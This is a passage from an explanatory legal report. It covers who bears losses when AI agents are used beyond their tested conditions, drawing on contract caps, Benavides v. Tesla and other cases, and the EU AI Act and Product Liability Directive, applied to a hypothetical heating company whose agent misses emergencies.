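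If the company compensates the injured householder and then claims that money from the provider under the contract, the same £60,000 may have to cover both losses. Anthropic's cap applies to its customers' negligence claims, so a customer would not necessarily avoid it by suing on a different legal basis. Some of these limits may be unenforceable, for example under English law if they are unreasonable standard terms. OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence. A company might use a similar exception if it could prove that the provider sold the agent for telephone calls knowing that it often failed on them.

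Most claims would run into difficulty before the liability cap mattered. Bristows point out that a higher cap helps only if the supplier has broken the contract, and a supplier that promised no more than good industry practice may have kept its promise. The firm suggest that good practice might include testing before release, starting with tightly restricted tasks, logging incidents and documenting known limitations. A supplier that had done all this could defend itself even though its agent missed 40 emergencies.

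### Agreements that stay private

Published terms are what a provider offers to customers with no bargaining power. Clifford Chance expects that buyers who pay substantial sums, or have a wider relationship with the supplier, can usually negotiate better terms, including AI-specific warranties, broader indemnities and rights to audit the agent. A bank, for example, may have a warranty for a stated error rate from a company whose published terms include none. Such negotiated contracts are normally confidential.

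Surveys provide only some of the missing information about contract terms. Common Paper can see signed contracts, but only those that use its templates. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)* explains that the company rates other clauses by comparing them with thousands of similar ones, but that such benchmarks for AI clauses are still developing. A buyer who asks for a defined scope or a retest after each model change therefore has little evidence of what other buyers have obtained.

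Disputes may also leave little public record. OpenAI requires binding arbitration, and Anthropic sends disputes with British business customers to a single arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. Other customers might never learn that a provider had settled a claim for far more than its published cap, or had relied on the cap to pay almost nothing.

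## Court decisions on automated systems used outside their limits

The decided case closest to the heating company's is *Benavides v. Tesla*. A Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash on a road that it had not designed its driver-assistance system for, even though the driver had gone against the owner's manual and was not watching the road. Tesla has appealed. Four decisions on other software show who is liable to an outsider when an automated system causes harm, but none of the five decisions divides a loss between a provider and a deployer.

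### The crash in Key Largo

The facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Beth Bloom, a federal district judge in southern Florida, decided which claims and expert evidence could go to a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road with no central divider. He was using Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering.

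McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. McGee had not read it, and the software let him switch Autopilot on anyway. He accepted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet.

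Tesla also had records of McGee's inattention. After repeated warnings, Autopilot would switch itself off for the rest of a trip, which the court called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. He often pulled over, shifted into park and then back into drive, and had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes on average. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

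### The operational design domain in court

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as particular roads, weather or times of day. It resembles an AI agent's validated conditions, but depends on the maker's design rather than on testing. The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it outside this domain. Tesla replied that Autopilot only assists a driver, who must supervise it constantly and decide when to use it.

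The victims' engineering expert, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla could easily have prevented this misuse and chose not to. He did not claim that the possibility of misuse alone made Autopilot defective. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the software already had a setting that made automatic steering unavailable. At least two other carmakers restricted their systems to suitable roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such safeguards to six carmakers, including Tesla, before 2019. Tesla also blocked automatic steering when a seat belt was unfastened or a door was open, so it did not leave every safety decision to the driver.

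Tesla objected that the other carmakers' systems allowed hands-free driving and therefore needed stricter safeguards. Judge Bloom left that dispute to the jury. But she excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla had taken a risk by releasing "beta" software, because he had not explained what the label meant or why it made the car more dangerous. A business suing over an AI agent labelled "preview" would similarly need evidence beyond the label itself.

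Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe. The victims needed to satisfy only the consumer-expectations test, which covers foreseeable misuse, so McGee's breach of the manual did not end the case. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, expects future claimants to argue that use outside a design domain is foreseeable misuse rather than user error.

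Causation was harder to prove. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and drivers of other cars had run the same stop sign. The victims had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash, though not necessarily the only or main one. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The district court held that a jury could conclude Autopilot's design had made him complacent.

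The judge also let the jury decide whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. Messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the danger of letting go, so she considered them instructions, not warnings. The manual did describe the danger. A driver's failure to read a warning normally defeats this kind of claim, but an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, which could make the failure Tesla's fault. A business deployer would have more trouble with this argument, because courts usually hold businesses to documents they accepted without reading, as happened to the construction contractor in *Mortenson*.

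Two claims failed before trial. The victims could not show a manufacturing defect, because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. A manufacturing defect claim over an AI agent that runs the same software for every customer would face the same difficulty. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

### The verdict and the damages

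On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), about $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share would have been $86.43 million, but he was not a defendant because he had settled separately with the victims for an undisclosed sum.

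The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing the total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

The victims benefited from being bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that if McGee had sued, the same fault percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, where comparative fault rules bar claimants who bear most of the blame.

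Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Judge Bloom had let the jury consider them because there was evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and refused to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, although it could have. She also cited public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's limits. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

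Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective. In February 2026 she refused, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

The size of the punitive award is a separate dispute. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would permit up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters calculate it from Tesla's share alone. The table shows what Tesla would owe under the possible outcomes, before interest.

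| Outcome | Punitive damages | Total owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court upholds the full award | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Appeals court enters judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 |

### The appeal

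Tesla's appeal (No. 26-10858) is before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, listed it as pending in August 2026.

Several organisations filed briefs for Tesla on 9 July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other trade and lobby groups, argues that the verdict makes manufacturers insurers against every reckless use of their products. The victims had faulted the car for lacking a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the product was made. It adds that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers of a danger as obvious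 as looking for a phone while driving at speed.

The brief also argues that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all, even though such systems could save many lives. Nobody claimed that every car needed these features, only that a car with Autopilot did.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That court reasoned that the system was state of the art and complied with industry standards. Judge Bloom had treated *Banner* as a different case because the court there apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have removed it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment or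 at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The victims argued in the trial court that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, and that it left the system unrestricted to collect more driving data and increase its profits. They said McGee's carelessness was the risk that better safeguards should have reduced.

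The argument from industry practice looks weaker for the road restriction than for the other two features, because other carmakers had such restrictions and Tesla's car could already identify the road. The incentive argument also leaves out Tesla's option of keeping Autopilot but confining it to highways. Tesla has a better argument on causation, since confining Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone. The victims' case therefore depends on the inference that he would have paid more attention if he had been steering the car himself.

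### How far the reasoning applies to office software

If the verdict stands, it will support the principle that a supplier may share the blame for use outside a product's design limits when the supplier could have prevented that use, even if the user broke the instructions. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the 33% reflects the missing road restriction, the weak monitoring of drivers, the warnings or all three. The trial court's rulings also do not bind other courts, and Britain has its own statute on self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

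In the heating example, the injured householder is in the position of Benavides and Angulo, and the heating company is in McGee's position. If the householder's damages were £300,000 and a court divided the blame as the Florida jury did, the provider's share would be £99,000 and the heating company's £201,000. In England, the householder could recover the full £300,000 from either company if both were liable, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation.

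The provider had at least as much control over its product as Tesla did. Blocking call transcripts is simpler than identifying a road, and any transcripts on the provider's servers could have alerted it to the use, much as Tesla's records showed McGee's strikeouts. The provider could reply that its privacy terms stopped it from reading customers' data. It would have a better defense for the reports about oil boilers, because those are harder to block.

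The company's own £400,000 loss is much less like the harm in *Benavides* because it is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for such losses between businesses and limit the buyer to claims under its contract. Unlike the victims in Florida, who had no contract with Tesla, the heating company has a contract with a £60,000 cap.

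The company's own fault would also reduce what it could recover. If it bore 67% of the blame, it would recover nothing in most American states under a comparative fault rule like the one Marquette describes. In an English claim for careless service, the same split would reduce the £380,000 attributable to the new conditions to £125,400, and an enforceable cap would reduce that to £60,000. The principle in *Benavides* therefore helps the householder much more than the company.

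A business may also find it harder to argue that it expected the agent to work in untested conditions. The Florida test concerns an ordinary consumer's expectations, and Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot. A company that negotiated a contract and received a description of the tests would have less excuse for expecting this. If the provider had oversold the agent, the company's position would be closer to that of a driver misled by Tesla's marketing.

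### Chatbots, hiring software and search summaries

A deployer usually cannot avoid responsibility to its own customers by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$650 in damages. This was a final decision on the facts, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts. The tribunal did not consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a software supplier.

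A German court took a similar approach in June 2026 when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that accompany its search results. Google was both the provider of the system and the business using it. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. By the same reasoning, a heating company could not rely on a notice that "AI can make mistakes" if its agent gave a householder false information. Schneier does not treat the ruling as secure, however, and it does not bind courts in Britain or the United States.

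An outsider may sometimes be able to sue the supplier directly. Derek Mobley was rejected by many employers that used Workday's software to screen job applicants. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it legally acted on their behalf. Mobley had alleged that the employers handed Workday their usual task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim.

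*Mobley v. Workday* carries limited weight in other cases. The court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether the software discriminated. Its reasoning also depends on discrimination statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents. A householder could not use those statutes against the heating agent's provider. But a provider whose software makes decisions in place of a customer's staff can no longer assume that only the customer will face a discrimination claim.

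*Garcia v. Character Technologies* addresses whether software is a product. A mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life after long conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

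After *Garcia*, an AI agent's provider could not safely assume that American product liability law covers only physical objects. But the distinction between design and content may be hard to apply. The heating agent's failure to reject call transcripts looks like a design choice, while its marking one report as routine is more like content. The ruling also helps defendants in one respect, since the district court in *Benavides* cited it for the rule that claimants who knew a product's risks cannot blame the supplier for failing to warn them. A heating company that knew nobody had tested the agent on calls would face that objection.

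### Settlements and missing judgments

Few such disputes reach a verdict. Crash suits against Tesla often end in dismissal or settlement, as Fortune (2025) reported before the *Benavides* trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury found that Tesla bore no blame. Two verdicts on such different facts cannot establish what percentage of the blame a supplier usually bears.

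Settlements continued after the verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 while on Autopilot, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026), the judge had already allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and found the name "Autopilot" misleading. A trial might have shown how a jury divides blame when the driver had believed the supplier's publicity. The terms are confidential, so the settlement amount is not public.

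Evidence can also be hard to obtain when the supplier holds it. According to Electrek, Tesla told the victims of a crash that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 Judge Bloom penalised Tesla for "willful" violations. A deployer whose contract gives it no right to an agent's logs could have similar trouble proving what happened.

Liability caps and arbitration clauses are also likely to keep many business disputes over AI agents out of court. The most relevant judgments between a supplier and a business customer are therefore still those on conventional software, such as *St Albans* and *Mortenson*.

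## The EU AI Act's division of duties

In *Benavides*, a jury decided after a fatal crash how far Tesla should have guarded against drivers who ignored the manual. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out in advance what providers and deployers must do about such risks. Its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities will be able to fine companies that breach these duties, but the Act gives no one a claim for damages, so it only indirectly affects who bears a loss.

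A British company that serves only British homes is outside the Act. The Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that supply AI systems in the EU and deployers located there. It also covers companies elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. To test the rules, suppose the heating company is in Ireland and the figures stay the same.

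### What applies in December 2026

An AI system is high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment and is either a safety component of certain regulated products or such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, unless a narrow exemption applies.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the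 legislators explain that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance harder than expected.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start does not have to comply with them unless its design later changes significantly, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A hosted agent may soon lose this exemption if its provider regularly replaces the model.

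The duties that already apply are much lighter. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that, since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This would cover an agent that answered the heating company's telephone, but probably not one that only sorts transcripts. Companies must also take steps to help their staff understand AI.

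### Intended purpose, instructions and misuse

The Act bases its division of duties on the provider's own description of the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. A provider can therefore make its tested conditions part of the purpose by writing, for example, "typed reports in English about gas boilers" in the instructions. Sales material counts too, so a brochure offering the agent for "all fault reports, by any channel" would widen the purpose to uses the provider never tested.

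The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers use that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. This matters for agents because one agent may pass another a task that the second agent's provider did not intend it to perform.

The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse. Article 9(2), quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to analyse the foreseeable risks of the intended use, and then evaluate the risks that may arise under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. If the heating agent were high-risk and its provider sold it to companies that service both types of boiler, the provider would have to consider what happens when customers submit reports about oil boilers.

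The Act is less clear about what a provider must do about the misuse risks it finds. Article 9(2) requires measures against the risks identified in the analysis of intended use, but that requirement does not mention misuse. A provider could therefore argue that it must evaluate the risks of misuse but need not reduce them. However, this reading would leave the evaluation with little purpose, and a provider would find it hard to justify leaving a foreseeable risk in place when a warning or a software block could remove it.

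Article 13, as worded in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires instructions that are complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must include the level of accuracy for which the provider tested and validated the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The large AI providers' published terms offer much less. For the heating agent, the instructions would have to include the 0.2% miss rate and identify the reports it covered.

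The deployer must then follow the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists these duties:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities if following the instructions may itself create a serious risk;
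- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

If the agent were high-risk and its instructions covered only typed reports about gas boilers, the heating company would break the first rule of Article 26 by giving it anything else. The provider could also be in breach if it had never evaluated that foreseeable misuse. Unlike the Florida jury, the Act does not divide the blame between them by percentages.

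The monitoring duty helps when conditions change without anyone deciding to change them. If a manufacturer introduced new fault codes and the agent began to miss emergencies, following the instructions would not entitle the company to keep using the agent. But six months of logs may not be enough for a dispute that reaches court years later.

### How a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 can move the provider's duties to another company. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

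- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider must make sure that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. It must also show this through a conformity assessment. The first provider is no longer the provider of that particular system.

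The first provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing and validation. If the first provider had seen its agent mishandle telephone calls elsewhere, it would have to tell the new provider. Unlike the American Law Institute's proposed rule on known defects, Article 25 requires this disclosure only after another company has become the provider.

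A first provider can refuse all of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a statement takes on the provider's duties without any right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Most providers therefore have a good reason to make one. Schnurr (2026) writes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that it is still unclear where the statement must appear and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards.

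The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tools, services or components it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release tools publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

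This rule has no exception for a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use, and the 2026 amendment did not add one. Schnurr points out that a first provider might therefore escape the duty to cooperate but still owe similar help because its system is now a component of someone else's. A small heating company would have trouble using the rule, since it would have to persuade a large supplier to sign an agreement outside its standard terms.

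The original provider may not learn that its role has ended. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor how they all use its product.

### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. EU product liability law uses the same term to determine who counts as a product's manufacturer.

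The table applies this definition to common changes, most of which Schnurr discusses.

| Change to a high-risk agent | More likely to be substantial | Less likely to be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool | The agent can now act with more autonomy or cause a new kind of harm | The provider assessed the agent with that tool |
| Changing the prompt | The new prompt unlocks a capability nobody assessed | The new prompt changes the tone of replies |
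| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | New kinds of data change accuracy or bias | Retraining follows a plan in the original assessment |
| Replacing the model | Accuracy changes beyond the assessed limits | The assessment allowed for the new version and its effects |

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion as well, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. Schnurr does not settle whether smaller changes would be, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the shortlist cut-off through settings the seller provides.

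A change to one system can also cause harm through another that has not been changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring tool receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate warning system uses those scores to set its alarms, so it may now be operating outside the range its provider tested. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system, but patients may be less safe.

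Official guidance is incomplete, as the Commission was still preparing guidelines on Article 25 in May 2026. Under its general 2022 guide to EU product rules, a modified product counts as new if the change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Routine software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Schnurr wants the Article 25 guidelines to leave out routine updates, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems, and suggests periodic checks on whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition.

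Fine-tuning can raise the separate question of whether the company has become the provider of a general-purpose *model*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes a proposal to decide this by how much computing power the modification used. A business could stay well below such a threshold and still make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, because a little training can change how an agent sorts emergencies.

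Suppose the heating agent had been high-risk from the start, and its assessment had covered only typed reports about gas boilers. If the company connected a transcription tool and the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 4%, it would probably have made a substantial modification, because the system's accuracy had changed. If its staff instead pasted transcripts into the same text box, the software would be unchanged, and the company would seem to have broken the instructions. The same emergencies would be missed either way, but the company would have the provider's duties in the first case and only the deployer's in the second.

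### Agents with no narrow purpose

A general-purpose agent may have no assessed purpose to compare a new use against. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, its intended purpose would depend on how the provider presents it. If the provider describes the agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them.

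This approach makes it risky for providers to leave a use unaddressed. Clearly excluding a use moves the risk to deployers, many of whom may not notice. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who says the rule could be a "massive time bomb". In its example, Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company may then have become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

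Schnurr is more doubtful about such cases. A company that builds a tool to rank applicants has clearly changed the purpose of the general-purpose system behind it. The change is less clear when a company's human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

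The same conduct can fit two definitions. An employer that screens CVs in breach of Microsoft's terms is using the system outside its intended purpose, so this could be foreseeable misuse, which a provider of a high-risk system must evaluate. It could also be a change of purpose that makes the employer the provider. The Act does not state how regular or deliberate the use must be. It would make sense to distinguish a company's decision to screen all applicants this way from one employee's experiment, but neither the definition of foreseeable misuse nor Article 25 does so.

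A harder case is an agent that enters a high-risk area without anyone telling it to. For example, an agent asked to fill a vacancy quickly might rank the applicants as one of its steps. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour, because the article is written for cases where someone chose to change the purpose. The Commission's draft would treat linked agents as one system if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. This would prevent a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product, but it does not settle who is responsible when nobody intended the purpose.

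### The gas emergency line

The heating agent is probably not high-risk as sold. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas and heating, but the Commission's draft limits this category to operators that a member state has identified as critical. "Heating" in this category means district heating or cooling. A company that repairs household boilers supplies neither gas nor district heating. The agent is also not part of a boiler, so it is unlikely to be a safety component of one. Using it for oil boilers or for calls from the company's own customers would not change this. If the agent is not high-risk, Articles 9, 13, 25 and 26 place no duties on either company in relation to the 40 missed emergencies.

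But suppose the company wins a contract to run a gas network's emergency line and uses the agent to classify the calls. Annex III, point 5(d), covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls from the public, or to set priorities for sending emergency first response services. The Act does not define "emergency calls". The European Commission suggests looking to EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication is a request for help from the emergency services, made to an answering point run by a public authority or by a private organisation that the member state recognises.

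Whether the use is high-risk would therefore depend largely on the line's official status. If Ireland recognised the line as part of the emergency services, the use would very probably be high-risk. If it were only a utility's number for urgent faults, the Commission's approach suggests that the use would not be. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the phrase more broadly. One reason to do so is that the Commission justifies the category by the danger to life, health and property, and a missed gas leak is just as dangerous when a utility takes the call.

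The format of the message would make little difference, because the telecoms definition includes text messages. Adding a human check would also make little difference, because the Commission lists as high-risk a system that marks waiting calls as life-threatening, even though a person decides what to do. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls is outside the high-risk category.

If the line did qualify, the provider's documents would decide who had which duties:

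| What the agent's provider had stated | Who has the provider's duties | What the heating company can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is for fault reports to boiler repair companies | Heating company | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
| The same, and nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system | Heating company | Possibly help under a written supplier agreement |
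| The agent is suitable for gas emergency lines | The agent's provider | Instructions that meet Article 13 |

In the first two cases, the heating company would have to assess the agent's risks and accuracy on emergency calls before using it. Neither company did this in the original example. A test on a few hundred realistic calls would probably have revealed a 4% miss rate, and the heating company could have chosen another system or kept its call handlers. In the third case, the heating company would remain a deployer and have to follow the provider's instructions. A brochure offering the agent for "all fault reports, by any channel" falls between the first and third cases, because a leak reported to an emergency line is arguably a fault report.

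### Fines and civil claims

Under Article 99, a company that breaches its duties as provider or deployer of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a heating company with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. The injured householder would receive none of this money. People can complain to the supervising authority, but the Act does not allow it to order compensation. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims easier to prove.

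A claim for damages must therefore rest on other law. Contract is the simplest basis for a claim between the two companies. If the provider had promised to comply with all applicable laws, breaching Article 13 would also breach the contract. But few AI contracts contain such a promise, and even with one, any enforceable liability cap would still apply.

In a negligence case, a court could treat the Act's duties as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A provider that never considered obvious misuse would look careless, and so would a deployer that ignored the provider's instructions or assigned no competent person to oversee the agent. The documents the Act requires would help prove either failure. They could also protect a provider that had described its tests precisely and warned against using the agent for telephone calls.

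Some countries go further and allow damages for breach of a law meant to protect people like the claimant, as Germany does under section 823(2) of its Civil Code. The AI Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so the injured householder would have a better argument under such a rule than the heating company, which only lost money. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so courts have had no breach of them to consider.

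Article 25 allocates regulatory duties, not damages, so becoming the provider under it would not automatically make the heating company liable for every injury. But if the company had put the agent on a recognised emergency line without assessing it, the householder could argue that the company had breached its duties. The agent's original provider could use the same breach to argue for a smaller share of the damages. That argument would be much weaker if the original provider had known that the agent mishandled calls and had failed to disclose this when the company asked.

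## EU product liability after December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives the injured householder a claim for damages, which the AI Act does not. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for injuries and for damage to private property, even if the manufacturer was careful. It treats software as a product, and it can make a provider liable for foreseeable uses that its instructions don't cover. Companies can't claim for lost money under the directive, so whether the heating company can recover its £400,000 still depends on its contract.

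### When the rules start

The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text read "after December 9" and that a correction changed the date. Without the correction, neither directive would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December.

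A hosted agent can start under the old rules and move to the new ones. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product that changes substantially through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. Replacing an older agent's model in 2027 could therefore bring the agent under the new directive, while a minor correction would not.

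EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and several are likely to be late. Reed Smith reports that by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve countries had prepared drafts. Seven, including Ireland and France, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a post on the Austrian blog digitalhandwerk.rocks. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the UK need not.

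The European Commission can start proceedings against a country that misses the deadline. In September 2026 it gave governments two months to answer formal letters about other overdue directives (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Such proceedings do not directly help an injured person. Under long-standing EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A householder in that country would have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If that failed, the householder might have a claim against the state for its delay.

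For the rest of the example, suppose that the heating company is in Ireland, that Ireland has implemented the directive, and that the provider first supplied the agent in 2027. The householder's damages are £300,000.

### Manufacturers and the losses they must cover

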